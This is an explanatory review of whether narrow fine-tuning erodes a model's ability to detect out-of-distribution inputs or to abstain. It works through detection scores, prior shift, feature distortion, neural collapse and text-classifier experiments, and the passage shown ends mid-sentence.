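# Does narrow fine-tuning erode a model's ability to recognize inputs outside its competence?

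## What it means for a model to recognize an input outside its competence

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of telling whether an input resembles a machine-learning model's training data. The task has become more pressing as developers fine-tune large general-purpose models, which means training them further on data from a single domain. A fine-tuned model may do its narrow job very well, but it may also process every input as part of that job. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning itself causes this.

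For example, in 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration ran a contest for skin-cancer diagnosis algorithms. Entrants received 25,331 training images in eight categories, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. The test set also contained scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions absent from the training labels, which entrants were supposed to put into a ninth category, "not trained". Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. On average the 25 best algorithms flagged 11% of the untrained conditions, about what picking at random among nine categories would achieve, and the top algorithm flagged only 1.6%. The 25 algorithms labelled an average of 47.1% as malignant, most often as basal cell carcinoma, probably because those tumours are pink, like scars and inflamed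 skin. In a separate comparison on part of the test set, dermatologists got 26% of the untrained conditions right and the algorithms 6%.

That is a serious failure to recognize unfamiliar inputs. It is harder to tell whether training on eight labels destroyed an ability the networks once had or they never had it, and answering that requires defining some terms.

### Base models, specialists and unfamiliar inputs

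A neural network computes its output through layers of arithmetic that use adjustable numbers called parameters. Pre-training sets those parameters using a huge, general collection of data. For language, this data is unlabelled text, and fine-tuning then adjusts the model with labelled examples from the task at hand (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*). The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, and a specialist is the result of fine-tuning it on data from one narrow domain or task. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning updates a small number of them or a few added ones.

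In a classifier, the second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, called features, that represents the input. The final layer converts the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. These probabilities always add up to one across the known classes, so a classifier with eight skin categories, none of them eczema, cannot label an image of eczema as outside all eight unless somebody adds a rule for doing so.

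An in-distribution (ID) input resembles the data a model was fine-tuned on, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input does not. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) points out that this boundary depends only on the fine-tuning data, regardless of what the model saw in pre-training. A general language model has probably processed thousands of cake recipes, but once developers fine-tune it to sort legal contracts, a cake recipe is OOD. Erosion is possible because the base model may already contain information about the recipe that fine-tuning could preserve or destroy.

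Inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class or topic missing from the fine-tuning labels. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) tested this with skin photographs, using 26 common conditions as ID classes and 199 rare ones, some with a single case, as OOD inputs. Under non-semantic shift, the labels still apply but the source, style or format has changed, for example when a melanoma is photographed with a different clinic's camera. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021) tested a detector on both kinds of shift, using images collected under a different protocol in one trial and images of unknown diseases in the other.

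Non-semantic shift is called "covariate shift" in most work on images and "background shift" by Uppaal and colleagues. It often occurs together with semantic shift. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) treat the two as separate axes and point out that a standard test, in which a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection must reject pictures from a collection of places, changes both at once. A good result on that test could come from detecting new content or merely from detecting a different style of photograph.

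Researchers agree that a model should reject inputs from a new class, but they disagree about inputs with non-semantic shift. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies count all of these inputs as ID, others count them all as OOD, and one proposal decides by whether the model predicts the input correctly. The last option is sensible for a deployed system, but it complicates comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change which inputs count as OOD.

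### Ranking, thresholds and refusal

"Detecting" an OOD input runs together three abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a number computed from a model's outputs or features that ranks inputs by how familiar they look. Here, a higher score means more familiar. The usual measure of how well a score ranks inputs is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes the AUROC as the probability that a random in-distribution (ID) input scores higher than a random OOD input, when ID inputs are the positive class. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

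A working system also needs a well-chosen threshold, λ. It accepts an input *x* if the score *S(x)* is at least λ and rejects it otherwise. The standard method is to choose λ so that the system accepts about 95% of ID inputs, without using any OOD data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) follows this method. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts at that threshold, so a lower value is better.

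Finally, the system has to decline when the score is low, for example by sending the image to a clinician or telling a user that the request is out of scope.

Ten invented scores of each kind show how these come apart.

| Inputs | OOD scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| ID | 97, 93, 90, 86, 82, 78, 71, 66, 58, 41 |
| OOD | 80, 69, 62, 54, 47, 38, 33, 27, 20, 12 |

Pairing every ID input with every OOD input gives 100 pairs. The ID input has the higher score in 88 of them, so the AUROC is 88%. Five of the twelve failures involve the single ID input at 41. With the threshold at 55, nine of the ten ID inputs pass, and so do three OOD inputs (80, 69 and 62), a false acceptance rate of 30%. With only ten ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten, which lowers λ to 41 and lets in half of the OOD inputs. One low-scoring ID input raises the false acceptance rate from 30% to 50% only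 because the sample is so small. Among a thousand ID inputs, it would fall within the 5% that the threshold may reject, and FPR95 would barely change.

Suppose fine-tuning adds 15 points to every score. All 100 comparisons come out as before, so the AUROC is still 88%. But the old threshold of 55 now admits five OOD inputs instead of three. Moving it to 70 restores the original behaviour exactly. This is the simplest form of a prior shift, in which every input is scored as more familiar although the model's evidence about each one is unchanged. FPR95 does not reveal the problem either, because testers recompute the threshold for each model, and they would notice the shift only if they kept the old one.

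Hendrycks and Gimpel report a case in which confidence scores ranked inputs well but were misleading as probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored higher still, and the AUROC for separating them from the noise was 90%. A user who took the 91% literally would have accepted noise as a digit, even though a well-chosen threshold could have caught most of the noise.

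All three abilities differ from OOD generalization, which means giving correct answers on shifted data. If a skin classifier trained at one hospital still diagnoses melanoma at another, it has generalized, but we still don't know whether it would reject eczema. Generalization and detection can conflict. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors rely heavily on non-semantic shift, so they tend to reject inputs from known classes that merely look different.

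Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of rejection, even on a dataset designed to test it. In the 2019 contest, the best algorithm reached 82.0% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) on images from Vienna and 58.8% on harder ones from Barcelona. That gap is in diagnostic accuracy, and it is not a clean test of an unfamiliar source because both cities had supplied training images. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, a later study on the same benchmark, left out the unknown conditions and kept 6,191 of the 8,238 test images. That is a fair choice for a paper on diagnosis, but a hospital cannot use the resulting accuracy to predict what happens when a patient has eczema.

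### Four OOD scores

Four scores recur throughout the literature. Two use the logit $f_c(x)$ of each class $c$, and two use the feature vector $h(x)$.

The maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the probability of the top class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

It has a blind spot. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged, so logits of (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) both give 0.976. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits. They define an energy that is low for familiar inputs. Its negative, at the default temperature setting of 1, is

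$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

For the two sets of logits above, this gives 5.02 and 10.02. Liu and colleagues show the same effect in a trained network. A photograph from the network's own domain and a picture of a house number received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

The other two scores measure distance from the training data in feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

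$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\max_c\,\left[-(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)\right]$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training examples in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that describes how the features spread around those averages. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a given step count for more in directions where the training data vary little. The minus sign turns a distance into a familiarity score. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread, and Sun and colleagues found that real features can fail a statistical test of that shape. Their own score drops the assumption. It rescales each feature vector to length one, $z=h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and finds the $k$-th closest training example, $z_{(k)}$:

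$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

The sign of a score is easy to misread when comparing papers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, uses the energy itself as the score, so a higher value means a less familiar input. Reading a score in the wrong direction turns an AUROC of 88% into 12%.

Sun and colleagues applied all four to one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested it on five OOD collections, including house numbers and pictures of places.

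| Score | FPR95, house numbers | FPR95, places | FPR95, average of five | AUROC, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.7% | 62.5% | 57.7% | 90.9% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 42.8% | 38.0% | 93.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% | 86.5% |
| *k*-th nearest neighbour | 28.0% | 47.8% | 29.2% | 94.6% |

The network is the same in every row. With the Mahalanobis score, it rejects house numbers very well but places very poorly. The energy and Mahalanobis scores tie on average FPR95 but differ by more than six points of AUROC. A claim that a model can detect OOD inputs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the score and the OOD inputs. The choice of score matters especially for comparisons with a base model, which often has no output layer for the specialist's classes and so no logits to score. Distances in feature space require only the features and a set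 of ID examples, so researchers can compute them before and after fine-tuning.

### When the model answers in words

A generative language model can reject an input by writing "I don't know" or "this is outside my scope", which researchers call abstention. An evaluator has to decide whether a given reply counts as abstention.

The simplest way to detect abstention is string matching, which searches replies for stock phrases. It misses abstentions with unusual wording, and it can wrongly count a reply that opens with "I don't know" and then answers anyway as an abstention. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) avoids free text by adding an "I don't know / none of the above" option to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the model picks it. This makes scoring trivial, but the added option also prompts the model to abstain, which ordinary users' questions don't do.

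Human readers can recognize abstention in any wording, but they are slow, so most recent studies use a second language model as a judge and have people check it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used a small Llama model as judge and measured 88% accuracy against manual labels. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model and a human agreed on 84 of 100 replies, and in 10 of the 16 disagreements only the judge found an abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks with software tools, reports only 4 disagreements in 200, and in all 4 the judge found an abstention that the human majority did not. Judges seem to err towards finding abstention. This matters mainly if the error rate changes with fine-tuning, which it may, because fine-tuning often changes a model's style and a judge that misclassifies hedged prose could be wrong more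 or less often as a result.

Some of the disagreement is over how to define abstention. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) instructs its judge to count a reply as abstention if the model recognizes that it is unsure or that the question is out of scope, regardless of whether the answer is correct. *AgentAbstain* also accepts partial abstention, in which the model blocks the problematic step and completes the safe ones.

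A count of abstentions should also be paired with a measure of unnecessary ones, because a model that refuses everything never misses an unanswerable question. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes abstention recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstains, from abstention precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the abstention rate on questions that call for it and the over-abstention rate on answerable ones. Both rates measure only whether a model declines to answer, and a model that never says "I don't know" may still have internal features that separate familiar from unfamiliar questions.

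### The comparison that answers the question

Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, to sort newsgroup posts by topic, then tested whether it could reject sentence pairs from a logical-inference dataset. Its FPR95 with the nearest-neighbour score was 41.0%. They fine-tuned another copy on some categories of news and tested it on the categories they had held back, where its FPR95 was 46.5%. By this measure, the two models are about equally mediocre at recognizing inputs outside their training.

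The base model's error on the same inputs was 0% for the inference sentences and 84.5% for the held-back news. Fine-tuning made detection much worse on the inference sentences, where it had been near-perfect, and cut the error almost in half on the news.

Showing erosion requires testing the same model on the same inputs, with the same scoring method, before and after fine-tuning. For generated answers, that means the same questions and the same judge. If the method uses a threshold, it helps to test the fine-tuned model with both the old threshold and one reset for that model, since only the test with the old threshold shows a prior shift. A poor score from a fine-tuned model alone could equally reflect a weak base model, an unsuitable OOD score or hard inputs. The skin-lesion contest doesn't rule out any of these explanations. Entrants submitted predictions from finished classifiers, and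 the conditions absent from training were hard enough that experienced dermatologists missed about three quarters of them.

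## What theory predicts about fine-tuning and rejection

Fine-tuning could weaken rejection in several ways, some much easier to repair than others. In the mildest case, the fine-tuned model can still tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones but accepts both too readily. In the most severe, it has lost the information that separated them. These cases should produce different results when rejection is tested before and after fine-tuning.

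### A change in the prior odds

Bayes' rule separates what a model assumes about its inputs from what it observes in one of them:

$$\frac{P(\text{ID}\mid x)}{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{ID})}{P(\text{OOD})}\times\frac{p(x\mid\text{ID})}{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}$$

The left side is the posterior odds that the input *x* is familiar. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on how common familiar inputs are. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often inputs like *x* occur among familiar inputs than among unfamiliar ones.

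Suppose a skin-lesion classifier receives a photograph of eczema, and the likelihood ratio for the input being within its competence is 1:10. With prior odds of 4:1, the posterior odds are 4:10, a probability of 0.29, so a system that accepts anything above 0.5 rejects the photograph. With the same likelihood ratio but prior odds of 99:1, the posterior odds are 99:10, a probability of 0.91, and the system accepts it.

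Fine-tuning could plausibly cause such a shift because every example in an ordinary fine-tuning set is familiar. A learner that estimated the prior odds of familiar to unfamiliar inputs by counting examples would get thousands to zero. Neural networks don't count like this, and most classifiers contain no explicit prior, so "prior shift" describes a network's behaviour, not one of its components. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in image classifiers, whose logits were biased towards the fine-tuned classes although their features were intact.

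Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so moving the prior odds from 4:1 to 99:1 adds about 3.2 to the log odds of every input. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, as did adding 15 points to every score in the earlier example. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves more generally that equivalent scoring functions have the same AUROC and the same false positive rate at any given true positive rate. To restore the old behaviour, the probability threshold would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.96, and the system would then reject the eczema at 0.91.

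Ranking inputs by their likelihood ratio gives the best possible AUROC, a result that *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) derives from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about hypothesis tests. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the ratio is also the best score at every individual false-positive rate. But computing it requires the distribution of OOD inputs, which developers rarely have.

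### Why softmax has no place for "none of these"

A standard classifier estimates neither the prior odds nor the likelihood ratio. Its softmax function only compares the known classes with one another, which explains the blind spot described earlier. Logits of (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.79, because a factor of $e^{10}$ cancels. With three classes, the top probability is lowest, at one third, when all three logits are equal. An input that strongly resembles all three classes produces the same output as one that resembles none.

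The energy scores are 2.24 and 12.24. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the top logit minus the energy score. The result is −0.24 in both cases (2 − 2.24 and 12 − 12.24), so softmax discards the difference between the two energy scores. Familiar inputs tend to have both a high top logit and a high energy score, so the subtraction cancels much of the signal that would help distinguish them from unfamiliar ones.

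The energy score may not solve the problem. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class, so it also stays the same when every logit shifts by the same amount. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) describes this shift as an extra degree of freedom and uses it to define a density over inputs, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't directly train that density to be correct. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to raise the energy score of the training inputs as a by-product of raising the correct logit. Since the loss includes no OOD inputs, nothing prevents their scores from rising too. If all scores rise by the same amount, the result is a prior shift.

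*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the ideal rule for rejecting both out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and inputs a system would probably misclassify. The rule compares the top class probability with the ratio of the in-distribution density to the OOD density. Softmax estimates only the class probability, and fine-tuning can make that estimate very accurate without improving the estimate of the density ratio.

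### How fine-tuning changes features

So far the features have stayed as they were. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed what happens when they move, using about the simplest network that has features at all. It computes

$$f(x)=v^\top Bx$$

where the matrix *B* turns the input into features and the vector *v*, called the head, turns the features into an output. Linear probing trains the head and leaves *B* fixed. Full fine-tuning trains both. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for *B* is

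$$\nabla_B L=-2\sum_i\left(y_i-v^\top Bx_i\right)v\,x_i^\top$$

Each training example adds a multiple of its input vector $x_i$ to each row of *B*. If a direction *u* is perpendicular to every training input, then $x_i^\top u=0$ and the features *Bu* never change. But the head, which all inputs share, adapts to the new features of the training data, and the network then applies it to the old features in directions like *u*.

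A small invented example shows the damage. Suppose the correct rule is $y=2x_1+2x_2$, pre-training has produced the single feature $x_1+x_2$, and every fine-tuning example has $x_2=0$. Linear probing sets the head to 2, which is right for all inputs. Full fine-tuning by small gradient steps, with the head starting at 0, ends with a head of about 1.25 and a feature of about $1.60x_1+x_2$. The model then computes about $2x_1+1.25x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but gives 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1).

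Kumar and colleagues prove a general result for models with good pre-trained features and a randomly initialized head. Under mild conditions, the error on inputs outside the span of the training data stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning, so early stopping doesn't avoid it. The bound depends on how badly the head is aligned at the start, which is why it can help to train only the head (linear probing) before full fine-tuning. In their experiments with real networks on ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning had higher average in-distribution accuracy than linear probing alone (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower accuracy on shifted data (59.3% against 66.2%).

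Their direct check on the mechanism used a network fine-tuned to recognize animals. The features of ID images moved by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The order is as predicted, but the difference is only 11%, far from the linear model's clean split between features that move and features that don't. That isn't surprising, because the OOD images showed other varieties of the same animals, such as brown bears instead of black bears, and must share most directions with the training images.

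A larger gap is that the theorem is about wrong answers on shifted data, not rejection. In the linear model, fine-tuning doesn't change the features of inputs perpendicular to the fine-tuning data. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion", but it doesn't necessarily remove the information that a detector uses. That information is lost only if something shrinks the directions that the new task doesn't need.

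### When classes collapse to points

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in classifiers late in training. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) describes its four properties. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean. The class means spread as far apart as possible, so the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle. The weights of the output layer line up with these means, and the classifier then picks the class whose mean is nearest to the input's features.

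Suppose a skin classifier has two classes and two features. The horizontal feature separates the classes, whose means are at −1 and +1. The vertical feature measures whether the image looks like a skin photograph, with skin at 0 and a picture of a house number at 3. Before fine-tuning, each class has a horizontal standard deviation of 0.8. An eczema photograph from neither class, horizontally midway between them at 0, is then 1.25 standard deviations from either mean, which is not unusual for a member of either class. If collapse reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, the same photograph is 10 standard deviations away and easy to reject.

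All the training images show skin, so the vertical feature doesn't help distinguish the classes, and training may shrink it a hundredfold. The house number's vertical position would then drop from 3 to 0.03. If its horizontal position is near +1, it would now sit inside a cluster of skin lesions.

Collapse should therefore make it easier to detect new classes that fall between the clusters, and harder to detect inputs from a new domain. But new classes may not fall between the clusters. If the network identifies basal cell carcinoma largely by its pink colour, pink eczema may land right on the carcinoma cluster, and tightening the cluster won't help.

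Harun and colleagues found evidence of the benefit in a network trained on 100 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. In tests on four OOD datasets, the more collapsed a layer was, the better it detected OOD inputs (a correlation of 0.77) and the less useful its features were for learning new classes (−0.60). However, these are correlations across the layers of one network, and layers at different depths differ in many ways besides collapse.

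The theoretical case for harm comes from Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They split each input into a domain part $x_d$ and a class part $x_y$, which are independent of each other, and assume that training minimizes

$$I(x;z)-\beta I(z;y)$$

Here *z* is the feature vector, *y* is the label and *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The constant β weights information about the label against the penalty for storing information in *z*. When all the training data come from one domain, keeping $x_d$ increases the penalty and adds no information about the label. The best solution therefore drops it, so $I(x_d;z)=0$. Starting from a pre-trained model doesn't change this optimum.

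Real training doesn't reach that optimum. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained image network on single-domain datasets and measured an FPR95 of 38.9% on inputs from other domains. The figure would have been about 95% if nothing in the features or outputs had separated those inputs from familiar ones. The network was worse at rejecting new classes from its own domain, at 61.8%. The theorem identifies a pressure on the features, but Yang and colleagues' claim that complete collapse happens "inevitably" is too strong for trained networks.

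*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, measures how far the compression goes. The means of *C* classes differ along at most *C* − 1 directions, called the class subspace. Suppose ID and OOD features differ by at most ε within this subspace and have an average squared length of at most τ² outside it. Then the distributions of their nearest-neighbour scores can differ by at most ε + 4τ². If ε and τ² are both small, the score can't separate ID from OOD inputs. A similar bound holds for the softmax and energy scores when the output layer responds little to anything outside the class subspace.

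The Mahalanobis distance magnifies directions in which the training data vary little, which could help it avoid this problem. But practical versions cap the magnification by adding a constant to the covariance matrix before inverting it.

Yang and colleagues found severe compression in six of their eight datasets, where the effective number of feature dimensions was close to the number of classes. In the other two, photographs of rocks and of rubbish, the features had about 62 and 13 times as many effective dimensions as there were classes. Images within one of those classes vary a lot, so a network cannot compress them as much without losing cues it needs. The theory therefore makes a testable prediction that narrow fine-tuning should do the most harm when the data are visually uniform.

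Some signal survived even severe compression. In 28 of 30 tests on those six datasets, OOD features had a longer component outside the class subspace than ID features did, so Yang and colleagues don't rule out that a scoring rule could recover it. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) gives a related diagnosis, arguing that the compression makes classifiers blind to simple geometric structures.

The two accounts of collapse conflict less than they seem to. Harun and colleagues trained on ImageNet, whose classes come from many visual domains, so domain cues also help identify the class. Such cues don't help when all the images are skin photographs or all are satellite images. DINOv2, a general-purpose network, had the opposite weakness without fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues measured its FPR95 at 81.21% on new classes within the same domain, but 1.09% on other domains. The fine-tuned RoBERTa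 models described earlier also performed differently on the two kinds of input, getting worse on foreign sentence pairs and better on held-back news categories.

### Learning always to answer

Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of classes, a generative language model can write "I don't know", but fine-tuning can remove the habit of doing so. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to assign a higher probability to each successive word of a reference answer. If every question in the data comes with an answer, every update trains the model to answer rather than abstain. According to the behaviour-cloning hypothesis, the model then imitates the form of the examples regardless of what it knows.

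Researchers often make a narrower prediction. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) argues that the harm comes from reference answers containing facts the base model doesn't know, because training then rewards plausible guesses. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of new facts in question-answering data. Models learned the new facts slowly, and their tendency to make false statements rose linearly as they learned them.

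The two versions make different predictions about a specialist fine-tuned only on facts that its base model already knew. It should abstain less if any one-sided data can teach a habit of answering, but not if unknown facts cause the decline. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) favours the narrower version, in which unknown facts are the cause. It finds that the responses developers attach to unfamiliar training examples shape how the model later responds to unfamiliar questions, so labelling those examples "I don't know" can teach abstention. This can work only if the model has some internal signal of unfamiliarity to associate with that response.

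However, fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that during pre-training, a model starts making false statements about people absent from the training data as soon as it acquires knowledge about the people in that data.

Behaviour cloning may amount to a prior shift in what the model says, adding the same amount to its log odds of answering any question. Suppose those log odds are 3 for a question it knows and −2 for one it doesn't, so it answers them 95% and 12% of the time. If fine-tuning adds 5 to both, it answers the known question almost always and the unknown one 95% of the time. The log odds still differ by 5, so someone with access to the model's probabilities could separate the questions by raising the threshold for answering, but a user who sees only the text can't.

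### A bound on the loss of abstention

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, connect abstention to changes inside the model. They let EA(θ) be the average abstention score, from 0 to 1, of a model with parameters θ on questions it should decline. For a base model with parameters θ₀,

$$|\mathrm{EA}(\theta)-\mathrm{EA}(\theta_0)|\le L_S\,\lVert W_U\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h_\theta(Q)-h_{\theta_0}(Q)\rVert_2\big]$$

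The vector $h_\theta(Q)$ is the final-layer activation for a question *Q*, and the matrix $W_U$ converts it into a logit for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The norm of $W_U$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. $L_S$ limits how fast the abstention score can change as the logits change. Moving the activation by a distance $d$ moves the logits by at most $d$ times the norm of $W_U$, which changes the score by at most $L_S$ times that product. Averaging over the questions proves the bound.

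A large loss of abstention requires the activations to drift. If $L_S$ times the norm is 0.5 and abstention falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the activations must have moved by at least 1.8 on average. But drift of that size doesn't guarantee a loss, because the activations could move in a direction that has no effect on abstention or increases it. With the same constants, the bound is uninformative once the average movement reaches 2, because a score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1.

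Shen and colleagues call the bound "intentionally modest". It uses the same $W_U$ before and after fine-tuning, so it needs an extra term for methods that also update this matrix. The bound also does not identify the cause of a loss, because a uniform shift towards answering would move the activations, and so would destroying the features that separate known questions from unknown ones.

### What familiar inputs alone cannot teach

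Developers usually have no sample of the OOD inputs that a specialist model will receive. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether a learner can learn to detect OOD inputs without such a sample. They call detection learnable if, for every pairing of ID and OOD distributions in a given family, the expected error approaches the best achievable as the ID training set grows.

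If the family contains every possible pairing, no algorithm succeeds, apart from trivial cases where the detector has no choice to make. This is because the ID and OOD sources can overlap. If some photographs could come from either source, the right decision about them depends on how common they are in each, but the training data come only from the ID source. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, so the failure isn't only due to the choice of threshold.

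Even when in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs don't overlap, OOD detection can't be learned in general. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors of limited complexity, under mild conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it remains impossible without the limit on complexity, even if the number of examples needed can vary from case to case. This is because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many ID distributions, and an OOD region may lie arbitrarily close to the training points.

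Garov and Chaudhuri show that OOD detection is learnable under a stronger assumption, that a gap of known width separates ID from OOD inputs. If the ID region also has a bounded size, the same number of examples is enough in every case. They suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead makes an assumption about the OOD inputs. It shows that if they are spread uniformly in a feature space, ranking inputs by their ID density in that space gives the best AUROC.

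None of these theorems implies that fine-tuning causes erosion, and a detector built on a base model faces the same limits. But a base model usually has an advantage that the theorems leave out, because its pre-training data may have included the inputs that are OOD for the specialist. Fine-tuning can also open or close a gap in feature space. In the two-feature example, it opened one around the eczema and closed the one around the house number.

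### Predictions for a before-and-after test

The table treats each mechanism as acting alone, although several could operate in the same model. For behaviour cloning, the AUROC is computed from an internal score because written answers have no adjustable threshold. An input from another domain, such as the house number, usually combines both kinds of shift.

| Mechanism | AUROC | OOD inputs accepted at the old threshold | Semantic shift | Non-semantic shift |
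|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | Unchanged | More | Accepts more new classes, but a new threshold fixes this | Accepts more changed sources and styles, with the same fix |
| Feature distortion | Falls if the lost information separated ID from OOD inputs | More or fewer, depending on how the scores move | Worse if new classes differ from known ones in the lost features | Worse if source or style was recorded in the lost features |
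| Neural collapse | Rises for new classes between clusters, falls for new domains | Hard to predict, because distances change scale | Better, unless a new class lands on a known cluster | Worse after training on a single uniform domain |
| Behaviour cloning | Unchanged if only the habit of answering changes | More questions answered, fewer abstentions | Answers questions on unfamiliar topics | Answers more readily whatever the source or style |

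## Experiments on text classifiers before and after fine-tuning

Text classifiers provide the most direct tests of these predictions. Researchers ran most of the experiments between 2020 and 2023 on encoders, language models that convert text into features but don't write replies. The usual ones, BERT and RoBERTa, have 110 to 355 million parameters, far fewer than the generative models of 2026. The results are partly of historical interest, but they include the clearest measurements from before and after fine-tuning.

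### Early tests without a baseline

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of model to label snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. They also gave the models newsgroup posts, image captions and other unrelated text, and ranked all the inputs by maximum softmax probability. The BERT and RoBERTa models averaged an AUROC of 88% to 89%. Older models, which used pre-trained word vectors or no pre-training, averaged between 49% and 73%. One that only counted words had an AUROC of 17% on the newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident when labeling a post about motorcycles or computer hardware than when labeling a film review.

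A year later, *NoiER* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) reached a gloomier conclusion. Jang and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned five encoders to classify news topics, fake news and the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19. They then tested how well the encoders distinguished out-of-distribution (OOD) text from in-distribution (ID) text, compared with naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies. On news topics, the encoders' AUROC was 74% to 79%, against 83% for naive Bayes. On the tweets, the encoders scored 41% to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while naive Bayes scored 73%. Jang and Lukasiewicz used the term "distribution collapse" for a fine-tuned model's high confidence about OOD text and inability to distinguish it from ID text.

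The tweet result may reflect softmax confidence more than fine-tuning. Sorting tweets into five sentiment categories is hard, so a classifier will often have low confidence on genuine tweets, even those similar to its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) extends this objection to classifiers in general, because their uncertainty is only about which known label fits.

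The two studies are compatible, because a fine-tuned encoder can beat an older network on one task and lose to naive Bayes on another. But neither study tested the encoders before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether fine-tuning changed the encoders' ability to recognize unfamiliar text.

### RoBERTa before and after

Uppaal and colleagues tested the same model before and after, using distances between features. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with cross-entropy alone and with two variations on it:

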